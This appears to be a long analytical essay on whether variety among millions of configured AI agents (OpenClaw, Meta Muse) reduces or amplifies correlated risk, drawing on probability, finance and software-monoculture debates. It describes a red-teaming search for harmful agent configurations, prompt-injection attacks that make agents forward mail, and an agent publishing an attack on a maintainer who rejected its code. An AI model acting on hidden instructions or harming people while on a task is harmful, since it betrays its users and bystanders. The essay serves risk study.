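# Does variety among millions of individually configured AI agents reduce or amplify risk?

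## Configured agents and the two opposing answers

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act. The program passes the model's output to tools that send mail, run commands, edit files or spend money, then returns the results to the model so that it can choose the next step. Many agents run on the same few base models, the trained language models that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta supply. The rest of an agent is its configuration, which is set by its operator, the person or organisation running it. The configuration includes instructions, a personality, memory, tools, add-ons and a schedule. Millions of people now have such agents, which can all be configured differently. Whether that variety makes the whole population of agents safer or more dangerous is an open question, and the two common answers contradict each other.

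### How one base model becomes many agents

OpenClaw is the easiest example to examine because most of its configuration is a folder of plain text files. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a free, open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Users choose the base model. *Agents Unleashed*, an early-2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 as the defaults and said models from Google, OpenAI, Moonshot and others were also available.

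Setting up an agent does not change the base model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The model computes each response from those weights and the text it receives. Apart from chance variation, two operators using the same model get different agents only because their software sends different text and offers different tools. Much of the differing text is in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation.

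*Agent workspace*, OpenClaw's guide to the agent's workspace folder, gives each file a separate purpose. AGENTS.md holds the agent's rules, priorities and instructions for using memory. SOUL.md sets its persona, tone and boundaries. USER.md describes the person the agent works for, including their preferences, relationships and current projects, in at most 4,000 characters. MEMORY.md keeps lasting facts and decisions, while separate daily logs keep the detail. Another folder holds skills, which are text files that explain how to use an outside service, sometimes with code attached. Many skills come from ClawHub, a public directory to which anyone can contribute.

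The file HEARTBEAT.md let an agent start work unprompted. It contained a short checklist, and OpenClaw woke the agent to go through it every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Newer versions have retired the file. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, an upgrade command moves the file's contents into an ordinary scheduled job that the operator can edit, and a fresh installation gets a job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes.

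The software assembles a new system prompt for every run. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, it starts with fixed sections that are much the same for everybody: instructions for using tools, an instruction to keep going until the task is done or blocked, and a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight. It adds a tailored passage for some model families, such as one on tool discipline and finishing tasks for GPT-5 models. It also inserts the operator's files, cutting any single file at 20,000 characters and the total at 60,000 unless the operator changes the limits. The prompt lists skills with their descriptions and file locations, and the model opens a skill's full text only when a task calls for it.

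Three details of this process matter for risk. First, the reminder about power and oversight is advisory, and operators can remove it, so hard limits have to come from tool permissions, approval steps and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running commands). Second, MEMORY.md belongs only in the operator's private session, so the same agent works from different text in a group chat. Third, the files change without the operator editing them, so two agents that start with identical folders can be quite different a month later. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends by telling the agent that the file "is yours to evolve" and that it should update the file as it learns who it is.

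### Layers of sameness and difference

An agent is a stack of layers, then, and different parties write them.

| Layer | Who usually writes it | Which agents share it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An AI developer | All agents running on that model |
| Agent software | The project or company behind the program | All installations of that version |
| Default template | The same project or company | All agents whose operators left the text alone |
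| Add-on skills | Third parties | All agents with that skill installed |
| Operator's own text | The operator | Often one agent, unless people copy it |
| Accumulated memory | Mostly the agent, as it works | One agent |

Engineers call a population a monoculture when its members share a component and therefore its faults. A population of agents can be a monoculture at one layer and vary widely at another, so the term "heterogeneity", or variety among agents, is not very useful unless the layer is specified.

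An OpenClaw agent running on Claude and a Meta Muse agent may share neither model nor program and still start out with nearly the same personality. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on the company's own base model, and Nat Friedman, a product head at Meta's superintelligence lab, has said that his team built the software from scratch. But when the app founder Ansh Nanda asked Muse to compare its files with OpenClaw's public code, Muse reported the same set of file names and a SOUL.md whose core sentences matched almost word for word, according to *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. An agent's description of its own files is weak evidence, but when asked about the match, Friedman did not dispute it and replied that Steinberger had got these things exactly right. The file names have also spread to the rival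 agent program Hermes, where a guide from Nous Research, *Which File Does What?*, has users edit SOUL.md and AGENTS.md.

The reverse arrangement, different text on top of a shared lower layer, is more familiar. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a Muse component called Sentinel that allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Every Muse agent would share any flaw in Sentinel, whatever personality its owner had chosen. OpenClaw's retirement of HEARTBEAT.md is a mild real case. The upgrade also removed a feature that suppressed duplicate messages, so agents with quite different checklists all became liable to send the same update twice, even though no operator had written anything to cause it.

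Researchers can test how much each layer matters by changing one and holding the others fixed. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. When only SOUL.md varied, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words. When only the base model varied and the files were left at their defaults, it ranged from 92 to 216 words. The operator's text therefore affected length more than the model did. But length is a crude measure of behaviour, and a terse agent and a talkative one may well fall for the same trick.

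### How many agents there are

The counts are large but hard to interpret. *Agents Unleashed* put OpenClaw at millions of installations within days of its sudden popularity in late January 2026. Moltbook opened at about the same time, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported more than 1.5 million registered agents there in under a week. By May, Wilson and colleagues were reporting just over 200,000 human-verified agents on the site. The two Moltbook figures measure different things, since verification presumably ties an account to a person, whereas registration shows only that something signed up. An estimate of how many separately configured agents were on Moltbook should start nearer the lower figure, though even that counts accounts rather than distinct configurations.

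By autumn 2026, a single commercial product, Meta's Muse agent, had overtaken these figures. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Active use was lower here too. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published some weeks after the launch, cited internal data showing that more than 3 million people prompted the agent at least once a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The account and usage figures may come from different weeks, so the ratio between them is rough.

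None of these sources records how many operators changed the default text at all. This matters because both answers below depend on how much the agents actually vary, and ten million accounts with an unedited template would vary very little at that layer.

### The two answers

The first answer is that variety reduces risk. With a large population of agents, people most fear correlated failures, which occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently. They need a common cause, such as one fault, update or input that makes many agents fail at once. Variety removes common causes, or at least limits how many agents they affect. A malicious message that works on an agent with one set of instructions may not work on an agent with another set, or the second agent may lack access to the bank account the attacker was after. A bad skill harms only those who installed it.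 Agents on different schedules will load a poisoned web page at different times, and the first victims give everyone else a warning. On this view, a million differently configured agents are much safer than a million copies, just as a mixed forest is safer from a single blight than a plantation of one species.

The second answer is that variety guarantees that some configurations will be harmful, meaning that an agent running under them is likely to do serious harm in ordinary use. Such configurations may be very rare, but with millions of operators writing their own instructions, combining skills nobody has tested together and letting agents edit their own files, somebody will end up with one. A vendor can test a single standard agent at length before release, but not every variant its customers will make. Nobody has to intend the harm, and perhaps nobody did when MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw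 agent, published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had turned down its code.

An experiment supports the claim that innocent-looking configurations can be harmful. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) describes a program that starts from a default OpenClaw agent and rewrites its files one at a time, looking for a configuration under which the agent takes a specified harmful action that nobody asked for. The experiment covered the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub and used simulated tools. For 75.1% of the skills, the program found at least one such configuration, on average only two or three changed files away from the default. A separate AI judge rated only 8.2% of these configurations as malicious in themselves. However, the program deliberately searched for harmful configurations, with up to 125 attempts each time, which real operators don't do. The result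 therefore establishes that harmful configurations exist close to the default, but not how often operators create them by accident.

Both answers face the objection that the variety is shallow. Thousands of personalities may run on the same weights and so share the same blind spots, habits of obedience and weakness for certain phrasings. If so, the first answer is falsely reassuring, because a message that exploits the model itself will get through whatever an agent's SOUL.md contains. The second answer is also weaker if training has confined the model's behaviour to a narrow band, because a million configurations would then produce only small variations within that band, and perhaps no dangerous outliers.

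The objection cannot be wholly right about the tail, at least for the models that Nöther and colleagues tried. Changing a few text files was enough to get harmful actions out of Gemma 4, the Google model behind most of their tests, and the same kind of problem appeared in a smaller trial with four other open models. These results give less support to the first answer, because finding harmful configurations separately for each model does not show that any one configuration is harmful on all of them. They do suggest that switching the base model would not solve the problem. The dispute depends on how much the operator's layers change the behaviour that causes harm, as opposed to tone and length, and that may differ from one kind of harm to another.

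### Three measures of risk

People who give opposite answers are often measuring different things. Suppose *N* agents run for some period and *X* of them fail. "The risk" could then mean any of three quantities.

- **The expected number of failures**, written E[*X*], is the average count over many such periods. It is the right measure when harms are separate and simply add up, as with deleted files or mistaken purchases. An insurer would ask for it.
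- **The chance of at least one failure**, P(*X* ≥ 1), matters when a single failure would be intolerable, so that a second or a hundredth adds little to the verdict.
- **The chance of very many failures at once**, P(*X* ≥ *k*) for some large *k*, matters when the damage comes from the coincidence. A bank can refund a few customers whose agents emptied their accounts. It may not survive a morning on which a hundred thousand agents do so, and "at once" here means faster than anybody can respond.

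The protective answer concerns the chance that very many agents fail at once, while the answer from the tail concerns the chance that at least one does. Both can be true, because a population could easily be varied enough to make at least one failure nearly certain and a mass failure very unlikely. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether the failures are linked, so variety changes it only by changing how likely agents are to fail on average. This happens if operators' edits, taken together, make agents more careful or more reckless than the default they started from.

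## What probability theory says about identical and varied populations

Suppose that 1,000,000 agents are running and that each configuration has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. To keep the counting simple, suppose also that every agent with a harmful configuration causes harm within the period considered. These figures are invented, but the way the results change as agents share more or less of their configuration doesn't depend on them.

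### One configuration or a million

If all the agents share one configuration, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million are harmful, and otherwise none is. If each agent has its own independent configuration, about 100 agents will be harmful, and the count will almost always fall between 70 and 130. The chance that none is harmful is 0.9999 to the power of one million, which is far less than one in a trillion trillion.

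The expected number of harmful agents is 100 in both populations. When all the agents share one configuration, either none or all million are harmful, and 100 is the probability-weighted average of those two outcomes. An insurer paying a fixed sum per harmful agent would expect to pay the same total for both populations, but would need far larger reserves for the identical one.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) applies the same arithmetic to two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. It pools the bonds and divides the pool into a junior claim, which fails if either bond defaults, and a senior claim, which fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time. Adding a third independent bond raises the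 chance of at least one default to 27.1% and lowers the chance that all default to 0.1%. People who think variety among agents protects are in effect considering the chance that all of them fail, while people who worry about the tail are considering the chance that at least one does.

Security specialists debated variety in operating systems twenty years ago. Dan Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (December 2005) gives the chance that an infection gets into a company with *y* machines as 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*, where *x* is the risk for each machine. By this formula, a company with 5,000 machines has an even chance of infection when the risk for each machine is about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 machines, that risk is about 1 in 144,000. With a million agent configurations, the risk for each would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 200 times lower than in the 5,000-machine example,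 for operators to have an even chance of no harmful configuration anywhere.

A reader commenting on *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, objected that Geer couldn't multiply the probabilities because infections in a monoculture are highly correlated. The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the monoculture look better or worse overall, because correlation makes both a completely clean company and a thoroughly infected one more likely than Geer's formula implies. Another commenter described the trade-off in almost the same terms people now use for agents, saying that mixed systems minimise the chance that one virus takes down the whole network but maximise the chance that it takes down some part of it.

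### Populations built from templates

Most real populations probably fall between these extremes, because operators copy from each other and many keep the default text. Suppose the agents are divided equally among *k* templates, and each template independently has a probability *q* of being harmful. The probability that at least one template is harmful is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

| Templates | Agents on each | Chance of at least one harmful agent | Chance of 10,000 or more | Standard deviation of the count |
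|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | practically zero | 316 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 63% | practically zero | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | practically 100% | practically zero | 10 |

The expected number of harmful agents is 100 in every row. The standard deviation is a typical distance between the actual count and that expected number.

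As the number of templates grows, the chance of at least one harmful agent rises steadily, but the chance of a mass failure first rises and then falls. If 10,000 harmful agents count as a disaster, a population with 100 templates is a hundred times more likely to suffer one than a population with a single template, because any of the 100 could be harmful and each is still shared by enough agents to cause the disaster alone. With 1,000 templates, ten would have to be harmful together, which is unlikely enough to ignore. A little variety can therefore be worse than none, and the risk depends on whether the largest groups of identical agents are big enough to cause a disaster on their own.

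Equal shares are also unrealistic. Suppose instead that 900,000 operators keep the default and 100,000 write their own configurations. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that at least 900,000 agents are harmful, which is almost as bad as full uniformity. There is also a more than 99.99% chance that at least one of the individual configurations is harmful. This population faces both kinds of risk, and variety among a minority of operators does very little to reduce the risk from the shared default.

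### How harm adds up

The safest row of the table depends on how total harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to that number, the average harm is the same in every row. If harm is severe only when many agents fail together, variety helps, as long as the groups are small enough. If a single failure is enough to cause severe harm, as when one agent gives away a secret that many of them guard, variety hurts. The chance of at least one failure is 1 in 10,000 with a shared configuration, but a failure is practically certain with a million independent ones.

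How the two populations compare depends on whether the harm curve is straight, convex or concave. On a convex curve, each further failure adds more harm than the last, so a population that swings between zero and a million failures is worse on average than one that stays near 100. On a concave curve, the first failures cause most of the harm, so the population that swings is better on average. A fixed threshold, such as 10,000 failures, is neither convex nor concave, which is why the table's column for mass failures rises and then falls.

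Different curves can apply to the same agents. An agent that reads mail and has a payment card might cause proportional harm through small purchases, single-failure harm by leaking a trade secret, and mass-failure harm by joining a run on a bank. Variety would not make such agents safer against all three kinds of harm.

### Small correlations in a large population

The cases so far assume that any two agents are either exact copies or completely independent. Agents with different instructions on one base model are probably neither. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. Agents on different models may also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which 48 programs written by coding agents on 23 models shared a substantial number of failures.

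The usual measure of the link between two agents is their correlation, *r*, which is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail or survive together. If each of *N* agents fails with probability *p*, and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the number of failures is:

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Each agent contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and each of its *N* − 1 pairings with other agents contributes *r* times as much. A million agents have almost a trillion such pairings, counting each pair twice, so even a tiny correlation adds a lot to the variance.

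With *p* = 1/10,000 and *r* = 0, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10. With *r* = 0.001 it is about 316, while the expected number of failures stays at 100. A correlation of 0.001 would be hard to detect in a pair of agents, but it means that if one agent has failed, the chance that another has failed too is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. They call the part of the formula in square brackets the design effect, a term that the UN Statistics Division traces to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, here about 1,000, so a million agents give about as much information about the failure rate as 1,000 independent ones. This matches the template table,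 where 1,000 templates also gave a standard deviation of 316. According to PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, the effective sample size equals the number of groups when members of each group are perfectly correlated.

A good safety record across a huge population may therefore be poor evidence that the failure rate is very low. Suppose a vendor's million agents go through a month without trouble, but carry only as much information as 1,000 independent agents. The vendor should usually expect a clean month even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

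Adding agents doesn't solve the problem either. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) split the variance of an average into a part that shrinks as the population grows and a floor that depends on the correlation. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, so even adding unlimited similar models would have removed only about half of the variance. These numbers come from stock trades, not harmful actions, so they don't apply to agents in general, but the floor exists wherever the average correlation is above zero.

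### Why the correlation does not settle the worst case

One measured correlation is not enough to calculate the risk of a disaster. The three populations below each have a million agents, with *p* = 1/10,000, *r* = 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 316.

| How the failures are linked | At least one fails | 1,000 or more fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent templates | 9.5% | 9.5% | practically never |
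| Conditions raise or lower every agent's risk together | about 50% | about 2% | practically never |
| Independent failures, plus a rare shock that hits everyone | practically always | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The middle row uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for a failure chance that varies from one period to the next. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) gives the distribution's variance in the same form as the formula above. For agents, the varying condition might be the number of malicious web pages in circulation that week. In most weeks the risk to every agent is tiny, but occasionally it is many times the average.

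People often account for correlation by treating the population as smaller than it is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), for example, replaces correlated comparisons with a smaller number of independent ones. Putting the effective sample size of 1,000 into the formula for at least one failure gives 9.5%, which is right for the templates but badly wrong for the other two populations. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that the problem is general. For any average rate and any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are two populations with those values such that, as both grow, at least one failure becomes certain in one but not in the other.

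Banks have the same difficulty with loans. In *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) considered 100 borrowers who each have a 1.7% chance of default, with a correlation of 1/6 between any two. The number of defaults the bank could be 99% sure of not exceeding ranged from 2 to 55, depending on how the defaults were linked beyond these pairwise correlations. The beta-binomial model gave 29.

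Their figures also show that correlation can make a population look safe. Under the beta-binomial model, raising the correlation from 1/6 to 1/2 increased the 99% figure from 29 defaults to 57. But the 95% figure fell from 11 to 5, and with a correlation of 5/6 it fell to zero. Stronger correlation made quiet years more common and the rare bad years much worse. An observer with only a few years of data would probably have judged the most dangerous portfolio the safest.

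In *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) study losses whose links are well understood in ordinary conditions but unknown in extreme ones. They prove that a very small change to the overall distribution can allow the worst possible outcome. In their credit example, the default probabilities are known exactly and the links differ only slightly from a standard model, yet the worst-case loss can be the entire portfolio. The last row of the table is a simple version for agents. Its failure counts would stay near 100 and pass any test of independence for thousands of years before all the agents failed on the same day.

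De Vecchi and colleagues concede that such extreme links may seem unrealistic, but argue against ruling them out when data on the tail is lacking. For agents, one known candidate for the shock is a fault in the base model or in an update to the agent software. The financial crisis is also a reason not to dismiss such links. Credit rating agencies were used to assessing bonds one at a time, but for pooled products they had to estimate how defaults were linked. According to Coval and colleagues, 27 of 30 such asset-backed products that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 were downgraded from the top rating to junk.

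The measured correlation between agents depends partly on the analyst's choices. Two agents that both fail a task almost everyone fails will agree more than chance would predict, but this may only mean that the task was hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline chosen for independence and with the choice of models and questions. This matters little for a common-sense definition of risk, because a hundred thousand agents that fail the same task have all failed, even if the task was hard. It matters more when someone claims that a new set of configurations has reduced the correlation.

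### When a shared default is safer

All of these comparisons depend heavily on the assumption that a shared configuration is exactly as likely to be harmful as the average individual one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the objections to having every employer use the same hiring algorithm. They find that variety does make better use of information, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the alternatives. An agent vendor's default could well be better than the average individual configuration, because the vendor can spend months testing it, while many operators will never test theirs.

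Let *d* be the chance that an expert-maintained default is harmful, and *o* the average chance for configurations that operators write. The default is safer when *d* is below a break-even value, which depends on how harm adds up.

| How harm grows | The default is safer if | Break-even when *o* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to failures | *d* < *o* | 1 in 10,000 |
| All at the first failure | *d* < 1 − (1 − *o*)^*N* | practically certain to be harmful |
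| With the square of the number of failures | *d* < *o*² + *o*(1 − *o*)/*N* | about 1 in 99 million |

If harm is proportional to the number of harmful agents, a shared default reduces expected harm whenever it is less likely to be harmful than the average operator's configuration. Across a million agents, a default with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful would cut the expected number of harmful agents from 100 to 10. If the first failure does all the damage, even a default that is likely to be harmful is safer, because a million individual configurations are almost certain to include a harmful one.

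Squaring the number of simultaneous failures is a moderate way to represent harm that gets worse as failures coincide, since ten times the failures do a hundred times the damage. With squared harm, the default has to be about 9,900 times safer than the average operator's own work, which expert maintenance seems unlikely to achieve. If operators are in fact copying from 1,000 templates, the default has to be only about 900 times safer, because the seemingly varied population already has mass failures.

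A shared fault in the base model narrows the gap further. Suppose such a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making every agent fail, whatever its configuration. If harm grows as the square of the number of agents that fail, the fault would account for about 99.9% of the average harm in the fully varied population. A default with a 1 in a million chance of being harmful would add only about a tenth to the total. The operators' variety would still help, but most of the danger would remain, and the vendor's effort would be better spent on the model.

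The gap between the first and last rows of the table creates a conflict between individual and collective interests. Each operator cares mainly about their own agent and has good reason to adopt the default once it is safer than what they would have written. If it is twice as safe, everybody may adopt it, which would leave the population far more exposed to a mass failure. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which two employers choose between a private algorithm and a more accurate public one. Each does better with the public algorithm whatever the other chooses, but under some conditions they would have hired better people if both had used private algorithms.

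An average can also be misleading about which operators should change. Suppose that 99% of operators write configurations with a 1 in a million chance of being harmful, and the remaining 1% write ones with a 1 in 100 chance. The average is still about 1 in 10,000. A default with a 1 in 100,000 chance would be safer than that average, but ten times riskier than what nearly all the operators had before. In a population of a million agents, moving everyone to the default would reduce the expected number of harmful agents from about 101 to 10. Moving only the riskiest 1% would reduce it to about 1, but those operators would have to be identified first.

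The break-even point shifts again if people repair a shared fault faster than scattered ones. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that undesirable behaviour may be easier to detect and eliminate when everything depends on one algorithm. An expert team might fix a harmful default within a day, while a harmful individual configuration might run for a month before its operator notices. In that case, the default could be thirty times as likely to be harmful as an individual configuration and still do no more proportional harm. This argument is weaker for mass failures, because a million agents may do their damage in less than a day.

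Geer described the choice for operating systems in much the same way, as one between embracing uniformity to manage risk consistently and avoiding it to survive. Later, *Software Monoculture* (2010), an essay on Schneier's site, accepted that diversity is important but argued that protecting the existing infrastructure matters more. The calculations here partly support that view when harm is proportional to the number of agents that fail, but offer very little support when harm comes from many agents failing at once.

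Average quality can also change because operators learn from each other. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one that has done better so far. When everyone saw everyone else's results, an unlucky start could make the whole group abandon the better option for good. Separate groups that didn't share results identified the better option more often. If all operators copy whichever configuration looks safest this month, they may likewise stop collecting evidence on a safer one. The simulation had only two options of fixed quality, which is much simpler than choosing among agent configurations, so it supports keeping some variety for testing more than having a million versions.

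### Repeated failures and finding the bad agents

Over many trials rather than one, lasting differences between agents affect how many of them ever fail. Suppose every agent in one population has a 10% chance of failing on each trial, while in another population half the agents never fail and half fail 20% of the time. Both populations average one failure per agent over ten trials. About 65% of the agents in the uniform population fail at least once, but only about 45% in the mixed population do, because the same agents fail repeatedly.

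About 7% of agents in the uniform population have three or more failures, compared with 16% in the mixed one. Counting incidents per agent can therefore reveal lasting differences between agents that the total doesn't show.

Variety also makes it worthwhile to remove agents that fail. Suppose operators shut down every agent after its first failure. Over ten trials, they would lose 65% of the uniform population, and the survivors would still fail 10% of the time because the removed agents were merely unlucky. They would lose 45% of the mixed population, all from the bad half, and the survivors' failure rate would drop to about 2%.

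Lasting differences between agents even make the total number of failures slightly steadier, as long as the agents fail independently. With a million agents, the standard deviation of the number of failures in one trial is 300 in the uniform population and about 283 in the mixed one. Variation in the failure rate made the total much less steady earlier because conditions raised or lowered every agent's risk together. Here, some agents are always more likely to fail than others, and the proportion of each kind is fixed.

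These benefits depend on several conditions that may not hold. Removing an agent after its first failure doesn't help if that failure is the catastrophe. Somebody has to connect each incident to the agent's configuration, which is difficult when only the operator can see that configuration. The differences between agents must also last, but an OpenClaw agent that rewrites its own SOUL.md may be harmless through a hundred trials and harmful on the next. An operator who shuts down a bad agent may also start a new one from the same files.

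Finding harmful configurations before they fail is harder in a varied population. In the original example, with 100 harmful agents in a million, an inspector picking agents at random would have to check about 9,900 on average to find the first. If the agents shared 1,000 templates, 1,000 checks would cover them all. Harmful templates are also easier to detect from incident reports. If a harmful configuration fails on 20% of trials, a template with 1,000 users would produce about 200 failures in the first trial, and anyone counting would see the pattern. A single agent with the same configuration would take about five trials on average to fail once, and its operator might well blame bad luck.

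## Lessons from software monoculture and malware

The calculations so far assume that failures are accidents, affecting either a single agent or many that share a fault. Attacks are harder to analyse because attackers choose their targets and can use one compromised machine to compromise others. Security specialists spent most of the 2000s arguing about whether variety protects computers against such attacks. They also gathered evidence on how malicious software, or malware, behaves once released on the internet.

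### The dispute over Windows

In 2002 Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this dominance a danger to society. They argued that an attacker could harm a whole country in two ways. One is to attack a single indispensable machine, such as the one that handles emergency calls, but governments can pay to protect such machines. The other is to start a cascade, in which every victim attacks further machines. The Nimda and Slammer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) had spread this way to huge numbers of Windows computers. They spread fast because each new machine was very likely to be similar to the last.

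Spare machines are a good defence against random faults, since two machines seldom break on the same day, but they don't stop a cascade if the spare has the same vulnerability and the worm can reach it. Geer and his co-authors therefore wanted different kinds of machine, and proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They also estimated, from the volume of Microsoft's code, that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. That is a complaint about quality, and Microsoft could have resolved it by improving Windows, without making the population of machines any less uniform.

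The firewall designer Marcus Ranum was the best-known opponent of the idea. In a mailing-list post, *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, Ranum (2005) called the whole concept of software monoculture "ridiculous" and said that administration costs go "off the chart" as systems become more varied. He had also objected in 2003 that each Windows machine was a little different from the next. The blogger chd (2004), in notes from a public debate on the subject, recorded the reply that Ranum put too much faith in the diversity of Windows software.

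Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), made a similar point with a biological comparison. Living things vary in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry, because that chemistry is efficient. Computers likewise have different firewalls and antivirus programs around standard interfaces. Agents also fit this description, since their configurations vary around a shared base model, but the comparison doesn't show that the arrangement is safe. Cyanide kills animals with very different immune systems because it blocks a step in the chemistry of respiration that they share.

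Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later partly changed his mind. His 2010 essay *Software Monoculture* lists three flaws in the original argument. The first, which Ranum had already pointed out, is that two computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, patches, antivirus programs and network connections. Schneier's evidence was the Storm worm, which infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

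Storm reached at most about 1% of the billion machines that shared a core. This is the most useful number in the dispute because it appears to show that configuration can protect such machines. However, *The Ecology of Malware* (Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues, 2008) describes Storm as a system of programs that recruited victims partly through waves of e-mail. Some machines presumably escaped because nobody opened the message, which has little to do with how they were configured. And 1% of a billion is still ten million captured machines, which is a mass failure in absolute terms.

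The second flaw was that the report had played down the drawbacks of diversity. Schneier thought that one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two systems run by people who knew each less well. The expert-run system corresponds to the well-maintained default in the earlier calculations. Architecture & Governance's *Software Monocultures* adds that a machine behaving oddly is easier to spot in a uniform fleet, though it concedes that the CrowdStrike outage knocked out companies that had standardised on Windows and CrowdStrike's security product.

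Readers of Schneier's essay objected that no single company has to run several systems. A farmer can grow one kind of potato as long as the country grows many. The objection applies well to agents, because each operator needs only one configuration and the variety across the population places no extra burden on them. The shortage of expertise remains, since operators who write their own configurations are acting as administrators, usually without training.

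The third flaw Schneier identified was that a choice between two or three products gives very little diversity compared with hundreds of potato varieties. Worse, a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components, so it is only about as secure as the weakest one.

The weakest component matters most when a break-in anywhere gives access everywhere, as when an attacker reaches an office's file server through one poorly secured laptop. Agents that belong to strangers mostly lack such connections, since hijacking one person's agent does not give access to another person's mail. But twenty company agents might use the same database password, and agents in a group chat might act on each other's messages without checking them. In those cases the group is only as secure as its worst configuration, and each new variant raises the chance that at least one is insecure.

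The internet did survive, in spite of the monoculture. Securosis, a security research firm, sided with Ranum in 2010 but thought the internet had survived because companies had become good at restoring systems from tape and patching the hole. An operator can restore an agent's files in the same way, but cannot make a trade secret private again after the agent has posted it in public. One reader added that most attackers wanted to exploit machines for gain, not knock them out, and that the risk from monoculture might return in a war fought with destructive attacks. The internet's survival may therefore have depended more on the attackers' aims than on the safety of uniform systems.

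### Variety where the attack lands

Two machines can differ in many ways and still be vulnerable to the same attack, because an attack depends on only a few of their features. eWEEK's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to add code-scrambling diversity to Windows Vista, which would vary one of those features while keeping Windows otherwise standard.

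Many attacks of that period overwrote part of a program's memory to make it jump to code at an address the attacker knew. If each machine loads its code at random addresses, the jump usually lands in the wrong place and the program crashes instead. Users see no difference, and administrators still have only one system to learn. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) analysed how attackers would react and argued that combining a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity is a sensible defence.

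Scrambling memory does nothing against attacks that don't depend on memory layout, such as persuading a user to type in a password. Switching vendors doesn't always help either, because the same types of flaw turn up in everybody's software. Securosis gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form and the program runs them. Prompt injection, the main attack on agents, is very similar. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or e-mail, and the agent follows text it was only supposed to read.

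A hidden instruction to forward the user's mail works if the model obeys it and the agent has a mail tool. Changing the agent's personality file may not affect either condition. Removing the mail tool, or requiring approval before the agent sends anything, stops this attack whatever the model does.

An agent vendor could imitate Vista by randomising something attackers rely on, such as the markers that separate the operator's instructions from outside text, and leaving the rest of the agent standard. This would help only against attacks that have to forge those markers. Unlike most operators' edits, though, it would be designed to make attacks harder.

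### Shared vulnerabilities and the repair queue

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, worked out when a firm should mix two kinds of software. In their model, attacks arrive at random, and software 2 suffers them at *m* times the rate of software 1. Attacks that exploit a vulnerability in both programs arrive at *c* times the rate for software 1. If *c* is 0, no attack works on both, and as *c* increases, the two programs' failures become more correlated.

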